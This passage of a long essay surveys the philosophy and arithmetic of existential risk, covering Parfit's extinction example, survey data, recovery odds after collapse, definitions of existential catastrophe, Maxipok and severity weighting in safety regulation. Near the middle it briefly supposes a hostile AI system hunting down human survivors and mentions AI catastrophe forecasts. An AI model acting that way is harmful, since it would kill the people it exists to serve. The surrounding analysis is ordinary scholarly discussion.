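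Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, that future was better than today in every way, without war, crime or depression, and humanity would reach it even if 80 per cent of people died. The table shows how many participants in each group thought the second gap was greater.

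| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Even fewer would probably have agreed if the question had used his own figure of 99 per cent killed instead of 80 per cent. Measured in deaths, the gap between nobody dying and 80 per cent dying is only four times the gap between 80 per cent and everyone dying. With 99 per cent, the first gap is 99 times the second.

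In the version with the excellent future, respondents are told that the survivors recover and that the future is good, and most then agree with Parfit. This suggests that people who reject his answer usually do so because they aren't thinking about the distant future or don't expect much of it, and less often because they think future people don't matter. The vivid wording may have swayed some respondents, though, and between a quarter and a third of the general public still disagreed. A poll also can't show whether they were wrong to disagree.

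### Whether a missing future is a loss

Some philosophers deny that extinction is a step in how bad an outcome is. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a *person-affecting* view, on which extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse. On this view, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist, and people who never exist miss nothing. A war that killed everyone would still be terrible, but only because of what it did to its victims. Parfit's first gap, between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, would therefore be about 99 times the second, between that war and one that kills everyone.

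A fair number of ordinary people seem to feel similarly. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next hundred years. In each of three samples, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad and 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad. Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons for calling it bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two are close to Parfit's reasons.

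Parfit's main objection to the simplest person-affecting view is the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that causes a deadly accident centuries later. The policy changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people killed in the accident would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy wasn't worse for any of them, but it was surely still a bad choice. A theory that counts only harm to particular people can't explain why the choice was bad.

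This is a serious problem for that theory, but it doesn't show that extra happy people make the world better. Someone could hold that, when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one where people are worse off is worse, without taking a view on how many people there should be. The opposite view, that more happiness is always better, implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people who flourish. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. He looked for a theory that avoids both problems but admitted he had not found one.

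Parfit also discusses the view that, within any period, the value of having more people has an upper limit, which today's population has nearly reached. On this view, adding a billion people now would add almost no value, but a century with no people would lose all the value it could have had. Parfit rejected the view because of how it treats suffering, but it shows that someone can see little value in a larger population and still think extinction far worse than near-extinction.

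### How much future there is to lose

The Earth may be habitable for a billion years, but humanity need not last that long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high should expect a short future and therefore have less to lose. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, another philosopher, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The chance of getting through i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

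F = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference gave a median of 19 per cent for extinction. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. Thorstad also considers futures that improve, so that the Nth century is worth N or N² times as much as the present one. The table gives F for each case, as a multiple of the present century's value.

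| Value of the Nth century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4 | 99 | 999 |
| N × v | 20 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| N² × v | 180 | 2 million | 2 billion |

In the simple model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. Surviving the century secures its value and the expected value of the future after it, which together come to v/r. Cutting the risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

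Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century could be no more than about 2 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing biological risks. Their estimates for biological weapons assumed that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for a million years. In one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50. If all risks together come to 20 per cent a century, it rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because other disasters would probably have ended that future anyway.

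Thorstad's objection makes the step at extinction much lower but doesn't remove it. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, a century holds about 10 billion lives, and four centuries hold 40 billion. If we also count a life that never begins as equal to a death, and assume that survivors recover, Parfit's second gap is about five times the first. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, it is more than 1,200 times the first. In this model the popular answer is correct only if the risk exceeds about 56 per cent in every century.

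Uncertainty about the risk also supports Parfit's view. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is permanently 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.1 per cent, should value the future at about 104 centuries, nearly all of it from the optimistic case. Many people who worry about extinction also think the danger is temporary. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent for five centuries and then fell to 0.1 per cent, the future would be worth about 330 centuries. Thorstad regards the view that the danger is temporary as poorly supported, but even a modest chance that it is right would greatly raise the value of the future.

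This arithmetic does not show that the future would be good. If the future held more misery than happiness, F would be negative and losing it would count in favour of extinction. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse.

### Whether the survivors would recover

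The 1 per cent who survive in Parfit's example would be 80 million people. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez asks how people would fare after three disasters that bring down civilisation. The mildest kills half of humanity and leaves buildings and climate intact. The next kills 90 per cent, wrecks infrastructure and causes something like a nuclear winter. The worst does similar damage but kills 99.99 per cent, leaving 800,000 people.

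Rodriguez calls extinction within about a generation "exceedingly", "very" and "fairly" unlikely in the three cases. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* converts these judgements to probabilities of below 0.01 per cent, about 3 per cent and about 17 per cent. Survivors could live on stored food while they learned to farm or fish, and more than a billion people already depend on small farms. Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought or an outbreak that killed one group would miss many others.

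Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^80, or 45 per cent. If each group has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all die out is about 1 in 5,000. The assumption of independence is the weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5 per cent chance of something that would kill every group, such as a hostile AI system that hunts survivors, the risk of extinction can't fall below 5 per cent however many groups there are. Rodriguez's estimates are also rough, and several rest on only a few hours of research.

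People could also survive and never rebuild. Rodriguez leaves out permanent stagnation and lasting tyranny, so the chance of losing the future must be at least as high as these estimates of extinction. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says in a post that full recovery is significantly more likely than not, but notes that there is almost no historical precedent for losing a large share of the world's population.

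A slow recovery matters more if the background risk is high. According to Hanson, early farming populations doubled about every thousand years. At that rate, 80 million people would need some 6,600 years to become 8 billion again. If the risk were 1 per cent a century, they would have about an even chance of lasting that long. If it were 20 per cent, they would have almost no chance, and at that higher risk the war with survivors would be nearly as bad as the war without them. But much of today's risk comes from advanced technology, which the survivors would have lost, so they might be safer than we are until they rebuilt it.

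### How many survivors are enough

Hanson assumes that humanity would need at least 100 survivors living near one another to avoid extinction, but he calls that number somewhat arbitrary. It might take many thousands if they were scattered and unable to meet. Rodriguez puts the minimum between 100 and 1,000 but doesn't treat it as a strict limit. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

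Biology alone can't settle how many survivors are enough, because that depends on what they are supposed to preserve. A hundred hunter-gatherers might keep the species going, and Hanson thinks their descendants could return to our level within 20,000 years. He thinks it matters little on a cosmic scale whether that takes one thousand years or a hundred thousand. Someone who values science and art, like Parfit's second group, would care less about the survival of the species than about whether its achievements resume. If a few hundred survivors were likely to remain hunter-gatherers permanently, that person would put the line at a much larger number.

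Human extinction might also be less bad if another species could take our place. Replying to Hutchinson (2026) in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that if a biological catastrophe killed everyone, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth remained habitable. Hanson also allows for this. If a successor had an even chance of creating a future as good as ours, the expected loss from human extinction would be half as large. That would matter little to anyone who values specifically human relationships and traditions.

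Each additional survivor also slightly improves humanity's chances, so no fixed number of survivors is both necessary and sufficient to save its future. If that number were 100, we would get the strange result that rescuing the hundredth person saves the entire future, while rescuing the 99th or the 101st saves one life.

### Replacing the step with a slope

That suggests replacing the step with a probability. Let s be the number of deaths, F the value of the future measured in lives, and q(s) the chance that humanity never recovers from a disaster that kills s people. The expected loss is

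s + F × q(s)

The *recovery function* q(s) is close to 0 for ordinary disasters and reaches 1 when everyone is dead. If it stayed at 0 until the last viable group died, the formula would reproduce Parfit's step. On Rodriguez's estimates, it starts to rise earlier. She guesses it passes 50 per cent between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

The curve is still extremely steep at the end. As the share of people killed rises from 90 to 99.99 per cent, which is 800 million deaths, q rises from about 3 to 17 per cent. It rises the remaining 83 percentage points over the last 800,000 deaths. If F is 40 billion lives, each of those 800 million deaths means the loss of about 7 future lives on average, and each of the last 800,000 means the loss of about 41,000. No single death accounts for the rise, but with deaths plotted on a linear scale, the curve would look almost vertical at the end.

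We can't tell from the recovery function alone whether extinction deserves most of the attention, because near-extinction may be much more likely. Every input in the following example is an assumption. Suppose a disaster has killed more than a tenth of humanity.

| Share of humanity killed | Probability | Chance of no recovery | Expected loss, as a share of F | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
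| 10 to 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% | 23% |
| More than 90%, but not everyone | 9.9% | 2% | 0.198% | 51% |
| Everyone | 0.1% | 100% | 0.100% | 26% |

A disaster that kills everyone at once is 50 times as bad for the future as one in the middle row, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the expected loss. If its probability rises to 5 per cent and that of the top row falls to 85.1 per cent, it accounts for about 95 per cent of the expected loss.

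The 2 per cent in the middle row is rather optimistic, since Rodriguez's case of 90 per cent deaths with a ruined climate gave about 3 per cent for extinction alone. If the 2 per cent is raised to 10 per cent, disasters that kill everyone account for 8 per cent of the loss in the original example and 82 per cent after the change.

These percentages also count only the lost future, not the deaths in the disasters themselves. If disasters in the top row kill 2 billion people on average and those in the middle row kill 7.6 billion, the expected death toll in the original example is 2.6 billion. The expected loss of the future outweighs those deaths only if the whole future is worth more than about 660 billion lives, or 66 centuries at the present level. If it is worth Thorstad's four centuries, disasters that kill everyone account for just 2 per cent of the combined loss from deaths and the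 lost future in the original example, but nearly half if their probability is raised to 5 per cent.

### When the line is natural

The extinction cutoff is a natural line between outcomes if the future is worth much more than the lives of everyone now alive and q stays low until very few people are left. Both conditions are compatible with catastrophes coming in all sizes. The line would be slightly blurred, because nobody knows whether 500 or 5,000 survivors would be enough, but outcomes on one side would be vastly worse than outcomes on the other.

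The same line can mislead people who use it to choose which risks to work on. In the original example, someone who funded only work against disasters that kill everyone would ignore three quarters of the expected loss of the future. Cremer and Kemp's objection to separating existential from catastrophic risks fits this case well, since a war that leaves survivors may still lead to a permanent collapse.

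AI may more closely resemble the example with a 5 per cent chance of total death. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply that an AI catastrophe is far more likely than a natural epidemic to kill nearly everyone. If those forecasts are even roughly right, focusing on extinction misses little of the future lost to AI but most of the future lost to natural disease. But the evidence behind the AI forecasts is thin. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

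## Existential catastrophe defined by the share of future value lost

Most definitions of existential catastrophe use the share of the future's value that an event destroys, because a permanent dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe even if it kills few people. These definitions therefore also need a cutoff somewhere between losing none of that value and losing all of it.

### Potential and expected value

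Bostrom's original definition covers events that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition makes clear what "potential" means.

One definition of humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. In her example, a dictatorship takes over the world and people have about a 1 per cent chance of ever overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential, although it will almost certainly never reach that future. She also rejects defining potential as what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible. That definition assumes people will act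 that way, and a lasting dictatorship is a disaster because they will not.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, used a similar dictatorship to argue that "potential isn't binary". They define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people are free and nothing if they are not. A takeover that leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape lowers expected value from 100 to 1. If escape later becomes impossible, expected value falls to zero. They count both events as existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the value that remained, even though the first destroys 99 times as much. If people escape instead, expected value returns to 100. They call this an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing the word "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien.

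Greaves favours a similar definition. The main alternative is to count the value an event actually destroys, but under that definition nobody could be sure that a takeover was an existential catastrophe until they knew how long it would last. Helping a stranger across the road would also be an existential catastrophe if it changed who was born and so led to a tyranny a century later.

### How much has to be lost

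"Drastic" and "a large fraction" both need a number. Slightly simplified, Greaves's test is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > c × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and c is a cut point between 0 and 1. The test measures the loss from C as a share of the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for c, adds that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and calls the choice "somewhat vague or arbitrary". She doesn't mind, because she thinks the concept itself is vague in the same way. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* takes "drastic" to mean roughly as bad as extinction, which suggests an even higher number.

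The choice of cut point affects which events count as existential catastrophes. If people had a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing the dictatorship, the takeover would destroy 70 per cent of expected value. It would be an existential catastrophe if the cut point were 50 per cent, but not if it were 90 per cent.

Whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how people divide history into events. If ten setbacks in a row each destroy 20 per cent of the value that remains, they leave only 11 per cent of the original. None of the ten is an existential catastrophe even with the cut point at 50 per cent, but they would be one if counted as a single event.

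The scale also depends on extinction being very bad. Greaves assumes this and says that people who disagree would need another benchmark. On the person-affecting view, where people who never exist lose nothing, the loss from painless extinction could be close to zero, and almost any serious harm would then count as an existential catastrophe.

### If futures fall into two clusters

The exact cut point would not matter if no likely future were near it. Suppose every possible future achieves either less than 2 per cent of the best possible value or more than 95 per cent. Cut points at 10, 50 and 90 per cent would then divide the futures in the same way.

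Bostrom made this defence in an email to the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had argued that people could improve the distant future in smaller ways than by preventing an existential catastrophe. Some historical accidents last a long time, such as the QWERTY keyboard layout or the wording of the American constitution, and better values or institutions might last too. In the email, Bostrom conceded that existential risk is "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices" if futures vary continuously. But he also called extinction "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

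If the values of possible futures fell into two clusters, that would justify a line between futures, but not between events. Even if every future is worth either 0 or 100, a dictatorship with a 30 per cent chance of escape destroys 70 per cent of expected value. The definition from Cotton-Barratt and Ord would therefore still need a cut point. The cut point would be less important, though, because people could compare how much each event changes the chance of a good future.

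### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom's rule of thumb for avoiding existential catastrophe, *Maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk*. In their main example, there is a 1 per cent chance that terrorists will kill everyone with biological weapons within the century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would reduce cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasted.

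If the future without a world government is worth 1 as long as humanity survives, the two options compare as follows:

- Without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- With the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The world government is the worse option, but someone following Maxipok would choose it, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count. In this example, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5 per cent.

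MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action x into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which people waste the opportunity to act. If an existential catastrophe leaves the future worth nothing, the total effect is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. It is the only term that counts under maxipok. The second is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04.

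If the government would instead destroy 85 per cent of future value, creating it is still not an existential catastrophe with the cut point at 90 per cent, so Maxipok recommends giving up a future worth 0.99 for one worth 0.15. With the cut point at 50 per cent, creating the government is an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok forbids it. Maxipok's advice can therefore depend entirely on a cut point that Greaves considers arbitrary.

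MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok would be justified if possible futures fell into two tight clusters, one with near-zero value and one with very high value, and nothing anyone did could produce a future in between. They call this assumption *Dichotomy*. If it were true, any civilisation that avoided the lower cluster would end up in the upper one, so a world government could not make the future 5 per cent worse and the trajectory impact would be close to zero.

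### Why futures might cluster

MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One, which develops an idea of Bostrom's, is that perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. People might work out what is right and do it. They might also become so rich that they ran out of selfish things to buy, and then even a weak wish to do good would determine how they spent the rest of their money.

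MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might know what is right and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind. Some selfish desires also have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend their wealth on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to their god.

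Another argument is that a near-best future may be easy to reach because value has an upper limit. Few of us would trade a society of 100 billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. If the upper limit is close to the value of this society, most surviving civilisations might get near it.

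But the limit would have to be low enough for most civilisations to reach and high enough that ours hasn't reached it yet. Badness also seems to have no such limit, so bad futures would vary enormously instead of clustering. A hell with ten times as many victims, for example, seems about ten times as bad. Humanity might eventually reach about 10^22 star systems, so even a minuscule chance that someone would fill them with suffering could make survival bad on balance. Extinction would then be preferable on this version of the view, which is the opposite of what Maxipok implies. One reader who replied to the paper doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people could choose to end them, but a cruel enough ruler could take away that choice.

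The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it was. Some evidence suggests that experiences differ this much. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. In informal polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50 per cent chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

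MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this argument, but they warn against assuming that good outcomes are unlikely just because most possible outcomes are worthless. For example, General Motors makes working cars even though almost every way of arranging matter fails to produce one.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi think two further problems count against Dichotomy, whichever argument one uses for it. The first is that several groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group makes the best possible use of its share and the others waste theirs, the future could achieve 10, 40 or 80 per cent of its possible value, depending on the size of that group's share.

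A reader objected that with enough groups the differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good. Averaging does narrow the range of likely outcomes, but the expected outcome can still change. If each of 1,000 independent groups has an even chance of using an equal share well, the total share used well will almost always be between 45 and 55 per cent. With only four groups, it could easily be a quarter or three quarters. If better institutions raised every group's chance from 50 to 55 per cent, the expected share would rise by five percentage points however many groups there were.

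Nobody knows, moreover, whether any of the arguments for Dichotomy is correct. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that the world government would make no difference to the long-run value of the future, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it would reduce that value by 5 per cent. The expected loss is 1 per cent, which equals the gain from removing the extinction risk. Even a strong belief in Dichotomy is therefore not enough to make the world government a good idea.

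That calculation assumes that the future is worth about the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the future would be worth far more if Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi answer that, by the same reasoning, we would have to give still more weight to theories on which the best futures are ten billion times better than the rest, and more again to even more extreme theories. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but philosophers have not agreed on a better way to compare value across moral theories.

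Maxipok might also be right if the effects of everything except existential catastrophes eventually faded. MacAskill and Assadi think this unlikely. They think it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals. Groups that settled other star systems might also be able to hold them against much stronger attackers. One reader replied that even an AI system with fixed goals would keep learning, and that new evidence could change how it understood those goals. But if even dictatorships faded in the long run, people would have reason to focus only on preventing extinction, and the wider idea of existential catastrophe would be of little use.

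### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The main objection in the online discussion of the paper was that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it makes little sense to call it false. On this view, it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a much stricter version, which says that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing existential catastrophe. A single counterexample is enough to refute that version, though a rule of thumb can still be useful despite many exceptions.

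The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most changes that permanently move humanity away from the best futures might leave less than 10 per cent of the value otherwise available. They would then be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean avoiding them. A few exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one, would not make the rule useless. Another reader pointed out that Maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

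These replies are convincing for measures with few political side effects, such as stockpiling vaccines or tracking asteroids. They are less convincing for decisions about who will control advanced AI or whether to form a world government, because the trajectory impact could easily exceed the existential impact. Such decisions require at least a rough estimate of both.

MacAskill and Assadi propose focusing on "grand challenges", not only on existential catastrophe. Grand challenges are issues where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This figure is also a threshold, but people can still compare the issues above it by how much value is at stake.

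### Continuous value and continuous death tolls

Futures can cluster by value even if disasters come in all sizes, and the reverse is also possible. For example, disasters could kill anywhere from a thousand people to everyone, with no gap in between, while any survivors always rebuilt and eventually reached a near-best future. An epidemic that killed 7.9 billion people would then destroy almost none of the long-run value, horrifying as it would be. Futures would fall into two clusters, those in which everyone dies and those that end up near-best.

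If AI disasters killed either fewer than a thousand people or everyone, there would be an enormous gap in death tolls. The surviving civilisations could still range from nearly worthless to nearly ideal, depending on who held power and what they did with it.

We therefore can't use the records of wars and epidemics to determine whether Dichotomy is true. If it is false, existential catastrophe is hard to define, because people have to decide how large a loss counts as drastic. A cutoff at extinction avoids this problem, and extinction could still involve a huge loss of value.

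Dichotomy, the claim that every future is either near-best or nearly worthless, also doesn't settle whether the expected loss jumps at some number of deaths. If survivors always rebuild, it jumps at extinction. If their chance of recovery falls gradually as the death toll rises, the expected loss rises gradually too.

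## Weighting harm by severity instead of drawing a line

If the expected loss rises gradually with the death toll, people can compare risks without deciding which side of a line each one falls on. They can give every possible event a severity weight, w(s), multiply it by the event's probability and add up the results. When severity distributions have tails as heavy as those found for war, this often doesn't lower the priority of extinction, even though it treats the death of everyone as just the far end of a curve.

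### Four kinds of weight

With a *linear* weight, w(s) = s, weighted harm is expected deaths. A *convex* weight such as s² rises faster than the death toll, so an event that kills ten times as many people counts a hundred times as much. A *concave* weight such as √s rises more slowly, so an event that kills ten times as many people counts only about three times as much. A threshold corresponds to a *step* weight, which is 0 below the cut point and 1 above it.

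A step is the limiting case of a smooth curve. Consider the weight

w(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + (50/s)^n)

which rises from 0 towards 1 and passes one half at 50 deaths. If n is 1, an accident that kills 40 people has a weight of 0.44 and one that kills 60 has a weight of 0.55. If n is 10, the weights are 0.10 and 0.86, and if n is 100 they are practically 0 and 1. The curve never jumps, but with a large n it separates the two accidents just as a 50-death threshold would. Anyone who objects to lines because they are abrupt should therefore object to steep curves too.

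Suppose a government has to rank three yearly risks. A factory has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that kills 100 people, a new disease has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a million, and a third danger has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion. The table shows the weighted harm of each. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Weight | Factory accident | Epidemic | Extinction |
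|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| s | 10 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| s² | 1,000 | 1 billion | 64 trillion |
| Step at 50 deaths | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Step at extinction | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |

The step at 50 deaths ranks the risks by probability alone, so the factory accident comes first, while the step at extinction gives the epidemic no weight. With weights of the form s^k, the factory accident comes first only if k is below 0.5, and extinction comes first if k is above about 0.77. Extinction can therefore come first even if k is slightly below 1, so that each additional death counts for slightly less than the one before.

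The linear weight values everyone's life equally, which is a good reason to prefer it. With s², rescuing one person from an accident that would otherwise kill 10 lowers the weight by 19 (from 100 to 81), while rescuing one from an accident that would otherwise kill 1,000 lowers it by 1,999. The same rescue counts about a hundred times as much because more people are in danger. With √s, it counts about a tenth as much. A convex weight such as s² makes more sense if large disasters do extra harm, for example by destroying hospitals and governments or lowering humanity's chance of recovery. But then it would be clearer to estimate that harm and add it separately.

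### Sloping lines in industrial safety

Safety regulators have used something close to severity weights for decades. They plot F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people, and compare the curve with a limit. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form of these *frequency-number (FN) criteria*:

F(n) ≤ C/n^b

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill anyone, and b sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −b. The Dutch line for industrial plants has a C of one in a thousand a year and a slope of −2. Accidents that kill 10 or more people should therefore happen at a plant at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. British regulators have used a slope of −1, so accidents ten times as deadly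 need be only ten times as rare. TU Delft calls the shallower slope risk-neutral and the steeper one risk-averse. Dutch authorities may accept a plant above the line if they give reasons, and they must also give reasons for accepting one below it.

An FN criterion resembles a weight of n^b, but it applies only to the worst point on the curve and does not add up the harm from accidents of different sizes. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that this can lead to unreasonable decisions. For example, a limit of F(n) ≤ 1/n is far too lax for a real plant but makes the arithmetic easy. Under this limit, a plant fails if its only kind of accident kills 100 people and happens 1.01 times a century, which averages about one death a year. A plant with accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths passes if F(n) is always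 1 per cent below the limit, even though it kills 7.4 people a year on average.

They also proved that FN criteria can be inconsistent. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the same limit. One system kills 10 people once every ten years and another kills 100 people once a century, so each only just meets the limit. If a regulator judges the two as one system, consistency requires the combined limit to be the sum of the separate ones, 2/n. The combined system kills 10 or more people 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, and 100 or more people 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02, so it reaches at most 55 per cent of its limit. By the same arithmetic, two systems that each exceed their limit by 10 per cent would pass easily if their owner presented them as one.

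Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which means multiplying the frequency of each accident by a weight for its severity and adding up the results. Sums do not have this inconsistency. In the counterexample, each system kills one person a year on average, so the two together kill two. The proof therefore counts against comparing a curve with a line, but not against weighting accidents by severity.

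Heavy tails create a further problem for FN criteria. If F(n) follows a power law with tail exponent α, then F(n) = f/n^α, where f is the frequency of accidents that kill anyone. Dividing this by the limit gives

(f/C) · n^(b−α)

which grows without end whenever b is greater than α. A tail with α below 1 must therefore eventually cross any line with a slope of −1 or steeper, however rare the accidents are. Suppose a hazard kills someone only once in a million years, a thousand times less often than the Dutch line allows, but its α is 0.53, as for wars between states. It crosses the Dutch line at about 110 deaths. A line with the same C and a slope of −1 lasts until about 2.4 million deaths, more than any chemical plant could cause. But for a hazard that could kill all 8 billion people, staying under even the shallower line would mean killing anyone at all no more than once in 45 million years.

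### Whether people want to avoid catastrophes in particular

The usual justification for a steep line is that the public especially dreads large accidents. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed the evidence and found more against this claim than for it.

They call someone *catastrophe-averse* if, of two risks with the same expected deaths, the person prefers the one whose possible death tolls vary less. Their example is the US president and vice-president, who avoid travelling on the same plane. If each flight had a 1 per cent chance of crashing, flying together would mean a 1 per cent chance that both die. Flying separately would mean a 1.98 per cent chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01 per cent chance that both do. Expected deaths are 0.02 either way, but if each outcome is weighted by the square of its death toll (s²), flying together is about twice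 as bad. People don't always prefer to split up, though. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a family of four should be encouraged to fly together, because if the plane crashed, none of them would be left to grieve.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Only three showed catastrophe aversion, 13 showed the opposite preference, and three were mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67 per cent of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse.

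The wording of the question can reverse the answer. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would certainly leave 400 dead, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent of respondents chose the gamble, but 72 per cent chose the certain outcome when they were described as lives saved. The type of hazard may matter too, since one survey found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents and another found none for road accidents.

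Rheinberger estimated k at 0.84 from the choices people made about road deaths. If that weight held at every scale, extinction would still rank first among the government's three risks, since k is above 0.77. But the survey covered between one and six deaths a year, and most of the others involved fewer than 1,000 people. We can learn little from them about how people would weigh billions of deaths, or whether anyone can imagine such numbers well enough to have a stable opinion.

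Some scholars think governments should give catastrophes extra weight whatever the public prefers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the certain death of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million die. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but Sunstein thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This is plausible because a country that lost so many people might not survive as a society.

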